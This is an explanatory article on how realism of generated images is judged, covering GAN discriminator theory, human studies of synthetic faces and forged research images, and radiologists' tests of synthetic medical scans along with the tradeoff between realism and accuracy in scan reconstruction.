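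### The best possible judge

The theory of GANs sets an upper limit on how well anyone can do in such a test. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest between the generator G and the discriminator D as

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is a set of random numbers, G(z) is the image that the generator makes from them, and E is an average over many draws. D's output is its estimate of the probability that an image is real. The discriminator tries to raise V and the generator tries to lower it. For any fixed generator, the best discriminator is

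D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_real(x) and p_gen(x) are the probabilities of the image x among real and generated images. If an image is three times as likely among the real ones, D* is 75%.

Suppose this ideal judge sees equal numbers of real and generated images and calls an image real whenever D* is above 50%. For each possible image, it sides with the larger of the two probabilities, so its accuracy is half the sum of those larger values. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Over all images, the averages add up to 1. The half-gaps add up to the total variation distance, or TV, which is 0 when the two collections have identical distributions and 1 when they have no image in common. Therefore

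highest possible accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

A person's accuracy a cannot exceed this limit, so TV must be at least 2a − 1, which equals 1 − f − m. An accuracy of 75% implies that TV is at least 0.5, while an accuracy of 50% implies only that TV is at least zero, which is always true.

For example, suppose real images fall into ten equally common categories and a generator makes flawless images of only five. The distance is 0.5. A judge who knew which categories were missing could reach 75% by calling every image from those categories real and everything else generated. A judge who looked only for visual flaws would find none and stay at 50%. Similarly, if a GAN's own discriminator can only guess, the generator may have matched the real images, or the discriminator may be too weak to find the difference.

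### Crowd workers and timed tests

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) reports an early test of this kind, with annotators recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. On handwritten digits, the annotators were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, they were right 78.7% of the time, but the researchers scored above 95% on images from the same model. By the formula, the crowd's CIFAR-10 answers imply a distance of at least 0.57, and the researchers' imply at least 0.90. Salimans and colleagues suggest that the crowd may have lacked motivation or familiarity with the images.

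They also found, without giving figures, that results "change drastically" when annotators learn which answers were wrong, because the feedback teaches them what flaws to look for. A test with a fixed procedure can still rank models. *Stacked Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) used the same web page, which shows nine images at a time and gives feedback, and collected 9,000 votes per model. The annotators' error rate was 24.4% with the paper's new design and 15.6% with a simpler GAN.

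*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) tried to standardize such tests and paid viewers for each correct answer. In the timed version, each image appears for between 100 milliseconds and one second. The exposure shortens after a run of correct answers and lengthens after a mistake, until it settles near the shortest time the viewer needs. Viewers needed 439 milliseconds on average for small images of faces made by StyleGAN, a widely used GAN. For two older GANs, the minimum of 100 milliseconds was enough.

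In the untimed version, 30 viewers judged each model after passing a qualifying test, and each viewer labeled 50 real and 50 generated images. The timed and untimed versions ranked the face generators in the same order. Without a time limit, viewers made errors on 50.7% of images when StyleGAN's faces were 64 pixels wide, which is no better than guessing, but on only 27.6% when the faces were 1,024 pixels wide. Resolution probably explains some of this gap, because shrinking an image discards detail. It may not explain all of it, because the 64-pixel and 1,024-pixel tests used different photo collections and separately trained models.

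### Faces that look more real than photographs

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked people to tell real faces from faces generated by StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, reanalyzed the answers and found that they differed by the race of the face. People called about half of non-White faces human, whether the faces were real or generated. They called 69.5% of generated White faces human, but only 52.2% of real White faces.

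Miller and colleagues repeated the test with 124 White American adults, who each labeled 50 real and 50 generated White faces. The participants again called more of the generated faces human, 65.9% against 51.1% of the real ones. Their accuracy was therefore about 43%, clearly below chance. Reversing every answer would have raised it to 57%, so they were responding to a real difference between the two sets of faces but interpreting it backwards.

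Miller and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 makes faces, especially White ones, that are unusually close to average because about 69% of the faces in its training data were White. Average faces seem familiar, and viewers took this familiarity as a sign that a face was real. A machine learning program that used attributes like familiarity and closeness to average could tell generated faces from real ones with high accuracy. Viewers who misjudged more of the generated faces tended to be more confident about them, so a developer could not make the judgments more accurate by keeping only the confident ones.

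Kramer, Jones and colleagues report in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) that knowing the person does not solve the problem of telling generated images from photographs. The table converts the figures from the other face studies to the same scale, including one for ProGAN, an earlier GAN that Zhou and colleagues also tested. The last column is the gap between the two shares. Ignoring sampling error, this gap is the smallest total variation distance consistent with the answers.

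| Test | Real faces called real | Generated faces called real | Smallest possible TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, StyleGAN, 64 pixels | 60.7% | 62.2% | 0.02 |
| Zhou and colleagues, ProGAN, 64 pixels | 65.6% | 46.2% | 0.19 |
| Zhou and colleagues, StyleGAN, 1,024 pixels | 73.2% | 28.4% | 0.45 |
| Nightingale and Farid, non-White faces | 51.3% | 50.5% | 0.01 |
| Nightingale and Farid, White faces | 52.2% | 69.5% | 0.17 |
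| Miller and colleagues, White faces | 51.1% | 65.9% | 0.15 |

These values describe the images people saw, which are not always typical of a generator's output. Miller and colleagues, for instance, used generated faces without obvious defects and real faces that resembled them in pose and expression.

Talent and training help people somewhat in detecting generated faces. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), people with an exceptional memory for faces performed at chance while ordinary observers performed below it, and training with feedback improved both groups. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025) tested 184 people and found that a short lesson raised accuracy by 3.69 percentage points. The trained group got better at spotting synthetic faces but worse at recognizing real ones, so the lesson probably worked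 partly by making people more suspicious of every image.

### Forged research images

An invented face does not misstate any particular fact, but Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested images that misstate a scientific result. They took 52 images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein each sample contains, and others were photographs of tumors from animal experiments. They asked ChatGPT Images 2.0, in plain language, to keep each image's appearance but reverse its result, for example by making a protein that had increased seem to decrease.

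Twenty-four researchers with doctorates, all active peer reviewers, judged the 52 originals and 52 forgeries without special training. Their average accuracy was 50.5%. They called 61.5% of the forgeries and 61.5% of the originals authentic. Since f + m = 1, their verdicts carried no information about which images were forged, even though each forgery reversed a finding.

The forgeries were still distinguishable from the originals. Luo and colleagues also ran three commercial detection programs, and the best, AI or Not, reached an AUC of 0.79. This means that if we pick one forgery and one original at random, the program has a 79% chance of giving the forgery the more suspicious score. An AUC this high requires a total variation distance between the two sets of at least about 0.35, or 0.22 at the low end of the margin of error. The reviewers' answers alone were consistent with a distance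 of zero.

The detectors still aren't a safe replacement for the reviewers, because another of the three performed at chance. A year earlier, *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* found that free detectors often gave opposite answers for the same image.

Luo and colleagues usually needed five to ten attempts per forgery and discarded the failures. The 61.5% miss rate therefore applies to images that a careful forger would submit, and the model's unselected output would probably fool fewer reviewers. This selection resembles training against a judge, since it keeps only the images that looked convincing to someone. Luo and colleagues propose remedies that go beyond judging how convincing an image looks. They want journals to demand uncropped originals and reviewers to check whether the biology makes sense, such as whether a protein appears at the right molecular weight.

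### Missing categories

Some flaws appear only across a collection of images. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) studied GANs trained on photographs of churches and bedrooms. It used a program that labels each pixel as one of 336 kinds of object, such as "person" or "curtain," to compare the total area of each kind in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. The church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. One bedroom generator left out people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

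To see how these objects went missing, Bau and colleagues then took real photographs that contained them and searched for the closest image that the later stages of the generator could produce. If the later stages can't produce an object, neither can the whole generator. The reconstructions showed the same scenes with nobody in them, rather than with badly drawn people, so someone who inspected any one of them would see an ordinary empty church.

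Rewarding images one at a time can encourage such omissions. Suppose viewers accept 90% of a generator's church pictures without people but only 40% of those with people, and people appear in one-fifth of real photographs. If the generator includes people at that rate, viewers accept 80% of its pictures. It can raise this to 90% by leaving people out, without getting better at drawing anything.

In extreme cases of this, a well-known failure of GANs, the generator produces nearly the same image every time. Salimans and colleagues attribute the problem to discriminators that examine each image separately, so their feedback can make images more realistic but not more varied. Their solution, minibatch discrimination, lets the discriminator compare each image with the others in its batch and detect when they are too similar.

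An ideal discriminator would detect missing categories even from single images, because its output for each image would depend on how common that image is in the real and generated collections. Real discriminators are more limited, and *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) cites a 2017 proof that one of moderate size cannot in general detect the omission, even when the generator drops a very large number of categories.

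### Copied training images

A generator can also pass a realism test by reproducing images from its training data. If the test takes its real images from the same training data, as HYPE does, a generator that returned stored training images at random would have a total variation distance of zero. The copying can be detected only by comparing the output with the training images.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, made this comparison for 41 generators, with 100,000 images from each. Most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10, a small collection with many duplicates, produced near-exact copies. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of pixel-for-pixel copying on three larger collections. A few outputs repeated the content of a training image with different pixels, but these made up less than 0.5% of one large model's images.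 The search could not rule out images pieced together from parts of several originals.

They also tested automatic scores meant to detect copying. They replaced the training images with other real images that the generators had never seen and so could not have copied. Two of the scores hardly changed, so they were mostly measuring something other than copying.

### Precision, recall and automatic scores

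Human tests are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic scores. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. The program Inception-V3, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. FID compares the averages and spread of these numbers between real and generated images, and a lower score is better. Poor realism and poor variety can both raise the score, so readers cannot tell from FID alone which is the problem.

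Researchers therefore introduced two separate measures. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble something the generator makes. A generator that draws perfect empty churches and nothing else has high precision and low recall. Tests in which people judge single images relate only to precision.

Standard recall can miss severe imbalance. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) started with 1,000 generated images of each handwritten digit and replaced a growing share of the digits 1 to 9 with extra zeros. FID rose, but standard precision and recall did not change until the other digits had disappeared, because they measure only whether the generator covers each kind of image, not how often it produces each one. At a replacement rate of 90%, about 91% of the images are zeros. Even if each zero looked perfect,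 someone who knew this could tell whether a single digit was real or generated about 90% of the time by calling every zero generated and every other digit real.

Making generated images look more realistic can also make them less varied. Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN's large face images with and without truncation, a setting that keeps the output closer to the generator's average. Truncation raised viewers' error rate from 19.0% to 27.6%, so the faces seemed more realistic, but it worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8, probably in large part because the faces were less varied. A developer who tuned this setting to fool viewers would have reduced variety without noticing.

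Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation between FID and human judgment across their six face generators. Six models are too few to settle this, but Stein and colleagues later ran a much larger test, in which more than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers about images from the 41 generators. Outside CIFAR-10, no common score computed with Inception-V3 correlated strongly with the participants' judgments. People found diffusion models the most realistic on three of the four image collections, and about equal to GANs on the fourth, which contained faces. However, FID often ranked GANs higher.

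FID disagreed with human viewers largely because of what Inception-V3 responds to. On face images, it often relied on regions outside the face. Stein and colleagues also checked whether the diffusion models produced less variety, which FID would penalize and viewers would not see, but this did not account for the disagreement. When they replaced Inception-V3 with DINOv2, a model trained on a large and varied set of images without category labels, the resulting distance followed human judgment much more closely.

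The improved score also showed why human judgment is an incomplete standard. Stein and colleagues compared two versions of a diffusion model, one with stronger guidance, a setting that pushes each image toward its category label. People found the more strongly guided images more realistic, but those images were less varied and had a worse DINOv2 distance. Stein and colleagues therefore treat human judgment as ground truth only for realism, and measure variety and copying separately.

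An automatic score that matches human judgment may stop matching it once developers train models to raise the score. Salimans and colleagues proposed an earlier measure, the Inception score, which is high when Inception-V3 classifies the object in each image with high confidence and the objects vary across images. The score matched human judgment well in their tests, but they warned developers to use it only on models trained by some other criterion, because training directly for a high score would produce adversarial examples, images that exploit weaknesses in Inception-V3.

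## Radiologists judging synthetic scans

Developers generate medical scans mainly because suitable real ones are scarce. In a large public collection of 108,948 chest X-rays, 77% show no disease and fewer than 1% show pneumonia, as Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*. A program trained on such a collection gets few examples of what it is supposed to find. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SurgRFO*, searched 18 years of surgical X-rays for an even rarer event, sponges, needle fragments and other objects left inside patients by mistake, and found 144 cases. Park, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, point out that expert labels are expensive and that publishing real scans always raises privacy concerns. Developers also use synthetic scans to avoid those concerns,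 which works if the generator has not copied a training scan.

Researchers often check synthetic scans with a visual Turing test, in which radiologists try to tell them from real ones. The radiologists usually see the scans one at a time, in random order and without a time limit. The researchers decide whether to discard the worst fakes beforehand, how large the images are, what to tell the radiologists and how to combine their verdicts. These choices can change the result as much as the generator does.

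### Which score counts as guessing

Myong and colleagues used StarGAN v2, a GAN that converts images from one category to another, to turn normal chest X-rays into ones with an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) or a lung mass. Five radiologists from three university hospitals tried to tell 55 generated X-rays from 48 real ones. They were right in 341 of 515 verdicts (66.2%), which is better than guessing (p = 0.006).

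According to the paper's abstract, the radiologists caught 147 of the 275 generated X-rays (53.5%), which did not differ significantly from 50%. But the individual readers' results add up to 159, or 57.8%. The paper gives that percentage elsewhere, and it fits the overall total of 341, so 147 is probably a misprint. Individual readers caught between 38% and 76%. With only five readers who differ this much, an average of 57.8% is still compatible with a true average of 50%.

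But a catch rate should be compared with the false rejection rate, not with 50%. As in the test of forged research images, verdicts carry no information when the two rates are equal, whatever their value. Myong and colleagues' readers rejected 24% of the real X-rays and caught 58% of the generated ones. They could see a difference, but often accepted an image when they were unsure.

Park and colleagues made the same comparison with body CT. Ten radiologists judged 150 real and 150 generated slices and were right 59.4% of the time. They labeled 51.9% of the generated slices as fake, and Park and colleagues call the images "indistinguishable from real images" largely because this is close to 50%. But the radiologists labeled only 33.2% of the real slices as fake, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They identified 77% of the generated slices showing where the chest meets the abdomen,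 a region with many organs that move with breathing.

In *Multi-Conditioned Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model (mDDPM) for Medical Image Synthesis*, Krishna, Wang and Mueller (2024) required that experts do no better than 50% at telling their generator's lung CT images from real ones. Three radiologists judged 30 images each and scored 45.56%, so the generator passed. The readers did not know that half the images were fake, and they called most of them real. A reader who called every image real would score 50% without examining them. With only 90 verdicts, the margin of error is also about ten percentage points in each direction, even if we treat the verdicts as independent.

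The more informative result is that 14 of the 20 images the readers called fake were real. This suggests that they saw no reliable sign of generation, although a reader told to expect fakes might have looked for one. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation* reports a similar result for brain MRI. In that 2026 study of pituitary tumors, two neuroradiologists called about 19% of the synthetic images fake, along with about 17% of the real ones. These rates are nearly equal, so the neuroradiologists were close to guessing by the stricter standard too.

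### Pooled votes, sample size and resolution

In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), radiologists could usually tell generated chest X-rays from real ones. The researchers generated the images with RoentGen, a diffusion model for chest X-rays, and had a radiologist remove those with significant unrealistic features. Sixteen other radiologists then judged 30 of the remaining images mixed with 30 real ones. On average, they correctly identified 74% of the generated X-rays and 86% of the real ones. When the researchers combined the readers' votes on each image, accuracy rose to 96.7%.

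Voting helps because readers make different mistakes. If 12 of 16 readers notice a flaw in an image, the majority gets the image right even though four readers missed the flaw. Suppose ten readers with the average rates from Park and colleagues' study judged independently, and a slice counted as fake if at least five of them called it fake. The group would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 59% for a single reader. The gain would be smaller if the readers tended to make the same mistakes.

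The individual miss rate matters in hospitals, where a scan often has a single reader, and when a developer uses one radiologist's verdicts as a reward. The pooled vote is better evidence of whether the generated images differ visibly from real ones.

Cronshaw and Williams asked 182 radiologists to judge 20 generated and 10 real scans of several types, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* (2026). The radiologists identified 75.0% of the generated scans and 83.4% of the real ones. Accuracy was 91% on X-rays and 70% on CT, but the differences between scan types were not statistically significant. 76% of the radiologists mistook one generated head CT for a real scan. Because the study used only 30 scans, a few unusually good or bad ones could change the averages, however many radiologists took part.

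The table compares the studies for which both error rates are available. The last column gives the smallest total variation distance consistent with the answers, calculated as for the face studies and ignoring sampling error.

| Study | Readers | Images | Generated scans caught | Real scans rejected | Smallest possible TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, body CT | 10 | 300 | 51.9% | 33.2% | 0.19 |
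| Myong and colleagues, chest X-ray | 5 | 103 | 57.8% | 24.2% | 0.34 |
| Wang and colleagues, chest X-ray | 4 | 1,600 | 45.0% | 7.6% | 0.37 |
| Cronshaw and Williams, mixed | 182 | 30 | 75.0% | 16.6% | 0.58 |
| Wong and colleagues, chest X-ray | 16 | 60 | 74% | 14% | 0.60 |

Wang and colleagues' readers caught the smallest share of fakes in the table, but they also rejected the fewest real scans, so they were not the worst at telling the two apart. They caught 56% of the X-rays that the models generated from text alone, but only 34% of those made by altering a real, normal X-ray.

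As in the face tests, low resolution can hide flaws. Myong and colleagues showed images of 256 by 256 pixels, while radiologists normally view X-rays at 2,048 by 2,048 or more, at least 64 times as many pixels. In Wong and colleagues' study, the least realistic features included bones, medical devices and small details such as blood vessels in the lungs. Resolution does not explain all the differences, because Park and colleagues' readers did worse than Myong and colleagues' despite seeing slices at the full resolution of a CT image, possibly because radiologists normally scroll through neighboring slices. The most common sign that a CT image was synthetic was a blood vessel with a strange shape or course, which should be easier to notice when a reader can follow the vessel from slice to slice.

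### Readers without a warning

Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues tested the effect of a warning in a 2026 *Radiology* study, reported in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Seventeen radiologists from six countries rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave a diagnosis for each. They did not know that half of the X-rays came from GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Afterward, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17, or 41%, said that some images were AI-generated. This figure is a share of radiologists and doesn't measure how many fakes those seven had recognized.

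Once the researchers revealed that some X-rays were synthetic, the same readers distinguished real from synthetic images with 75% accuracy on average, with individual scores ranging from 58% to 92%. On another set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, average accuracy was 70%. Wong and colleagues' readers averaged 80% on images from the same generator, even though a radiologist had removed the least realistic ones. A score on a visual Turing test therefore depends on the readers, images and instructions as well as the generator.

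Radiologists who haven't been warned about fakes can reasonably assume that a scan is real. If one hospital scan in 1,000 were generated, radiologists with the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured would raise about 170 false alarms for every fake they caught. The warned results therefore show what radiologists can see when they look for fakes. The unwarned results are closer to what would happen in a hospital, although hospitals would presumably have far fewer fakes than this test did.

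Looking for a disease also differs from looking for a fake. Wong and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that the readers spent about 30 seconds on each X-ray when making a diagnosis but less than 9 seconds when deciding whether it was real. The readers also looked at partly different areas in the two tasks, so experience with diagnosis may not carry over to detecting fakes. Neither Tordjman and colleagues nor Cronshaw and Williams found that more experienced radiologists did better, though Cronshaw and Williams found a small advantage for specialists in the relevant field.

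Specific practice seems to help more. Park and colleagues taught two of their radiologists the typical flaws of generated CT slices, using examples from outside the test. When the two repeated the test, the share of generated slices they caught rose from 47% to 62%, while the share of real slices they accepted stayed at about 72%, so they had become better at telling the images apart, not just more suspicious. But this result comes from only two readers, who had already seen the test images.

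### Whether generated disease is too typical

Myong and colleagues also asked their radiologists to diagnose 103 real and 103 generated X-rays. Each image belonged to one of four equally common categories. The radiologists did better on the generated images.

| Category | Correct on real X-rays | Correct on generated X-rays | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung mass | 38.5% | 25.3% | 0.056 |
| Pleural effusion | 61.3% | 80.8% | < 0.001 |
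| Enlarged heart | 48.3% | 83.5% | < 0.001 |
| No findings | 88.7% | 81.9% | 0.122 |
| Average | 58.6% | 73.7% | < 0.001 |

The paper's explanation is that a GAN's generator learns whatever features lead the discriminator to classify its images as real. An enlarged heart or a pool of fluid is large and distinctive, so training may exaggerate it and make the disease easier to recognize. Lung masses are small, and the generator seems to have rendered them less clearly. The radiologists identified 25.3% of the generated masses, about the rate expected from guessing at random among four categories. The difference from their rate on real masses narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it only suggests that the generator did worse on masses.

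Label errors are another possible explanation for the high scores. Many of the real X-rays came from public collections labeled by a program rather than a doctor. If a label was wrong, a radiologist who made the right diagnosis would have lost a point. Such errors could lower the scores on real X-rays even if generated disease were no more typical than real disease. Myong and colleagues list unreliable labels as a limitation, although experts had checked samples.

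Other evidence that generators exaggerate disease is mixed. RSNA quotes Tordjman as saying that fake X-rays "often look too perfect," with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and unusually clean fractures. This resembles the finding that generated faces are unusually close to average. But JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that diagnostic accuracy in the same study was about 92% on both real and generated X-rays, which leaves little room for generated disease to be easier to diagnose. In Wong and colleagues' study, the radiologists' diagnoses matched the original reports for 55% of real and 59% of generated X-rays, a difference that chance could explain. Some generators therefore plausibly exaggerate disease, but the evidence doesn't establish that all of them do.

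If it does occur, it could be useful for teaching, as Myong and colleagues suggest, because students can learn from clear examples. But students and diagnostic programs also need borderline cases, which a collection of obvious examples would lack. Testing images one at a time can fail to reveal that omission.

### Usefulness for training diagnostic programs

Fooling radiologists is neither necessary nor sufficient for a synthetic scan to be useful. Researchers usually test usefulness by adding synthetic scans to a diagnostic program's training data and measuring the program's performance on real scans.

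Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez compiled such results in their review of 160 studies. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised classification accuracy by a median of 4.3% and recall, the share of true cases that a program finds, by a median of 5.3%. For segmentation, where a program outlines an organ or tumor, the gain was only 1.2% in the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two outlines overlap. Programs trained on synthetic images alone generally did worse than those trained on real images, with a median loss of 10.2% in the Dice coefficient. The reviewers judged only 60 of the studies to have a low overall risk of bias, so the median gains may be overstated.

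The medians combine studies with and without evidence from human readers, so they cannot show whether scans that radiologists find more convincing also train better programs. Individual studies suggest only a loose link. In the bone marrow study, a pathologist's feedback raised both the approval rate and the usefulness of the images. In Hu and colleagues' study of objects left inside patients, two radiologists recognized 70% and 75% of the synthetic images as synthetic. Yet adding 2,000 synthetic examples to the original training data reduced the share of objects that one detection program missed in real X-rays from 79% to 33%. Two other programs also improved, as did all three on cases from a second hospital system.

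Hu and colleagues' method may explain part of this success. It generates a background without any forgotten object, then inserts a generated object at a plausible place. The program being trained therefore receives the exact location of every object even if the picture looks slightly artificial, and correct locations may matter more for training than a convincing image.

Myong and colleagues' generated X-rays were also useful. Training with them raised the best program's accuracy across the four categories from 78.7% to 83.9%. The gain looks modest partly because 77.1% of the test X-rays had no findings, so a program that always gave this answer would have scored almost as well as the original one. Balancing the training data equally with rotated, flipped and otherwise altered real X-rays did not help the best program, which scored 77.5%, so the improvement came from more than balancing the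 categories.

### Task-based assessment

Myong and colleagues' diagnosis test is an example of task-based assessment, which scores an image by whether someone can use it to make a defined diagnosis. This requires a task, such as detecting fluid around the lungs, and a set of images with known answers. It also requires an observer, who can be a radiologist or a program, and a score, such as the share of correct diagnoses. An image can pass this kind of test but fail a visual Turing test. For example, a radiologist may recognize an X-ray as generated because of a strange collarbone but still find the fluid easily.

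The result applies only to the chosen task. An X-ray that shows fluid clearly may have a rib missing or a false sign of another disease, and a test about fluid would not detect either error. An average score can also hide failures within the task. Myong and colleagues' overall score of 73.7% includes results for lung masses that the radiologists could hardly identify.

If radiologists diagnose generated disease more accurately than real disease, the generated cases may be too easy. To represent real patients, they should be about as hard to diagnose as real cases and lead to similar mistakes. Rewarding a generator for every correct diagnosis would tend to make it exaggerate the signs of disease, because subtle but accurate cases would receive less reward.

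An invented patient has no body to compare the scan with, so the right diagnosis is the label that the developer asked for. A radiologist who gives that diagnosis shows only that the image conveys the label. When software reconstructs or alters a scan of a real person, the image may be wrong, so a radiologist can read it perfectly and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

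## Realistic scans that misrepresent the patient

Hospitals use software to shorten MRI scans, lower the radiation dose of CT and convert one type of scan into another. The ground truth for each output is the body of the patient scanned. The software may add a realistic detail that the patient doesn't have (a hallucination) or remove a real one (an omission).

### Tumors added and removed to match the training images

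Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to convert brain MRIs from one type, FLAIR, to another, T1-weighted. The two types show the same anatomy with different contrast, so the conversion should neither add nor remove a tumor. They compared four training methods that differ in their loss, the quantity the network is trained to reduce.

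| Method | What the loss penalizes | Needs both scans of each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | An output that does not pass for a real T1 image | No |
| CycleGAN | The same, plus any difference from the original after a second network converts the output back to FLAIR | No |
| Conditional GAN | A FLAIR image and output that do not pass for a real pair | Yes |
| L1 | Differences in brightness, pixel by pixel, from the patient's real T1 image | Yes |

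The researchers analyzed the plain GAN only in theory and trained models with the other three methods. They started with 1,700 image slices, half of which showed a tumor, and set aside 300 for testing. For each method they trained 11 models, raising the share of T1 training images with tumors from 0% to 100%. CycleGAN's FLAIR training images remained half healthy and half with tumors.

The more T1 training images contained tumors, the more often CycleGAN's outputs appeared to show one. A model trained only on healthy T1 images removed tumors from the scans of patients who had them. A model trained only on tumor images added tumors to scans of healthy brains, and some of the added tumors were hard to spot.

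This result occurs because CycleGAN's discriminator, which judges realism, compares the outputs with the T1 training images. Suppose half of the patients have tumors but only 20% of the T1 training images show one. An accurate converter would produce tumors in 50% of its outputs, and a good discriminator would learn that this is too many. To get a perfect score for realism, the converter would have to match the training images by wrongly removing the tumor from at least 30% of all outputs, or at least three out of five patients who have one.

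Two clear weaknesses of the experiment are that it used synthetic MRI scans from a public collection and that a small neural network, rather than a doctor, decided whether each output showed a tumor. This classifier was right on only 80% of test images. If it erred equally often in both directions, it would report tumors in 20% of tumor-free images, and a real change of ten percentage points would look like a change of six. Such errors would make the trend look weaker than it was, although the classifier may also have made different mistakes on converted images than on real ones. In some examples, the classifier correctly reported a tumor for all 33 models, yet the tumor visibly shrank or grew with the training mix. The experiment is good evidence that the problem exists, but because its training sets were deliberately extreme, it doesn't show how often hospital software does the same.

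### Cycle consistency and paired scans

The conversion back to FLAIR, known as cycle consistency, is meant to stop CycleGAN from ignoring the patient's scan. But it only compares the original FLAIR scan with the recovered one, so it misses errors in the T1 image that the second network reverses. If the first network removed every tumor and added one to every healthy brain, and the second reversed both changes, every FLAIR scan would be recovered perfectly even though every T1 image was wrong. If half of the patients were healthy, the share of T1 images with tumors would also be correct.

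If the first network only removes tumors, the second network must know where to put them back. The first network can hide this information in the T1 image, for example as a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice. Cohen, Luck and Honari cite earlier research on this kind of hidden encoding in CycleGAN.

Paired scans make the error detectable because a conditional GAN's discriminator receives the FLAIR image along with the output. A FLAIR image with a tumor and a T1 image without one are an unlikely pair. The classifier's results were more stable for this method than for CycleGAN, but the pixel errors still varied with the share of tumors in training. The L1 method varied least. It failed mainly when the training images had no tumors and the test images did. When every training image had a tumor, it could still convert healthy brains, probably because a slice with a tumor also contains plenty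 of healthy tissue.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to CycleGAN. The other two methods trained on paired scans from the same patients, so their FLAIR and T1 images always had the same share of tumors. Only CycleGAN had to learn from two collections with different shares. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pairing the scans and how much came from matching the tumor shares.

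### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Training against a real scan of the same patient also has a drawback, because the results often look blurred. An incomplete scan usually fits several possible originals, and the estimate with the smallest average squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. If a bright spot is equally likely to be present or absent, the average shows it at half brightness, which may look like neither possibility.

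The tradeoff that Blau and Michaeli proved applies to every measure of distortion, not just squared error. They define the best realism that any method can reach at a given accuracy as

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here X is the true image, X̂ is the restored one and Δ measures the difference between them. d measures how far the restored images, as a collection, differ from the collection of real ones, so a lower P means better realism. By the theorem, P(D) never rises as the permitted distortion D increases. For most common choices of d, the curve is also convex, so the tradeoff is most severe at its two ends. A method already close to perfect realism loses a lot of accuracy for the last small gain in realism.

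Some method always achieves perfect realism with at most twice the smallest possible squared error. One such method picks a possible original at random, in proportion to its probability given the scan (a draw from the posterior), and its squared error is exactly twice the minimum. When Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs for enlarging photographs, none combined the lowest distortion with the best realism. The most realistic programs had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times the lowest, which corresponds to almost twice the squared error.

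### A worked example with one number

The tradeoff is easiest to see with a single number in place of the image. Let X be a patient's true value, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The scanner measures Y = X + N, where N is independent noise with the same distribution.

The most accurate estimate of X is Y/2. Its error is X − Y/2 = (X − N)/2, which has a variance of 0.5. But Y/2 also has a variance of only 0.5, while the true values have a variance of 1. The estimates therefore vary too little across patients, much as a blurred image has too little contrast. The table compares Y/2 with three estimates that have the correct spread. The last column gives the share of patients each estimate classifies correctly if a value above 0 means disease.

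| Estimate | Variance of the estimates | Mean squared error | Patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Y/√2 | 1 | 0.59 | 75% |
| Draw from the posterior (Y/2 plus new noise of variance 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Draw that ignores Y | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Y/√2 has an error of 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The posterior draw has an error of 1 because the true value and the draw vary independently around Y/2, each with a variance of 0.5. A draw that ignores Y is independent of the patient's true value, so its error is the sum of their variances, 1 + 1 = 2.

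The last three estimates all have the same distribution as X. A judge who sees only the estimates cannot tell them from true values or from each other, no matter how many the judge inspects. All three therefore receive the same reward, although their errors range from 0.59 to 2. Using any of them, doctors would diagnose half of all patients, which is the correct share, but which patients they diagnose would depend on the estimate. A judge of realism could reject only Y/2, yet it leads to the same diagnoses as Y/√2.

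If the judge also sees the scanner's reading, as a conditional GAN's discriminator does, it can detect the draw that ignores Y. But it will also mark down Y/√2, whose correlation with the reading is 1, compared with 0.71 for true values. Only the posterior draw has the right relationship to Y, so an ideal judge would prefer it, even though its squared error is about 70% higher than that of Y/√2. The judge needs X to rank the estimates by accuracy.

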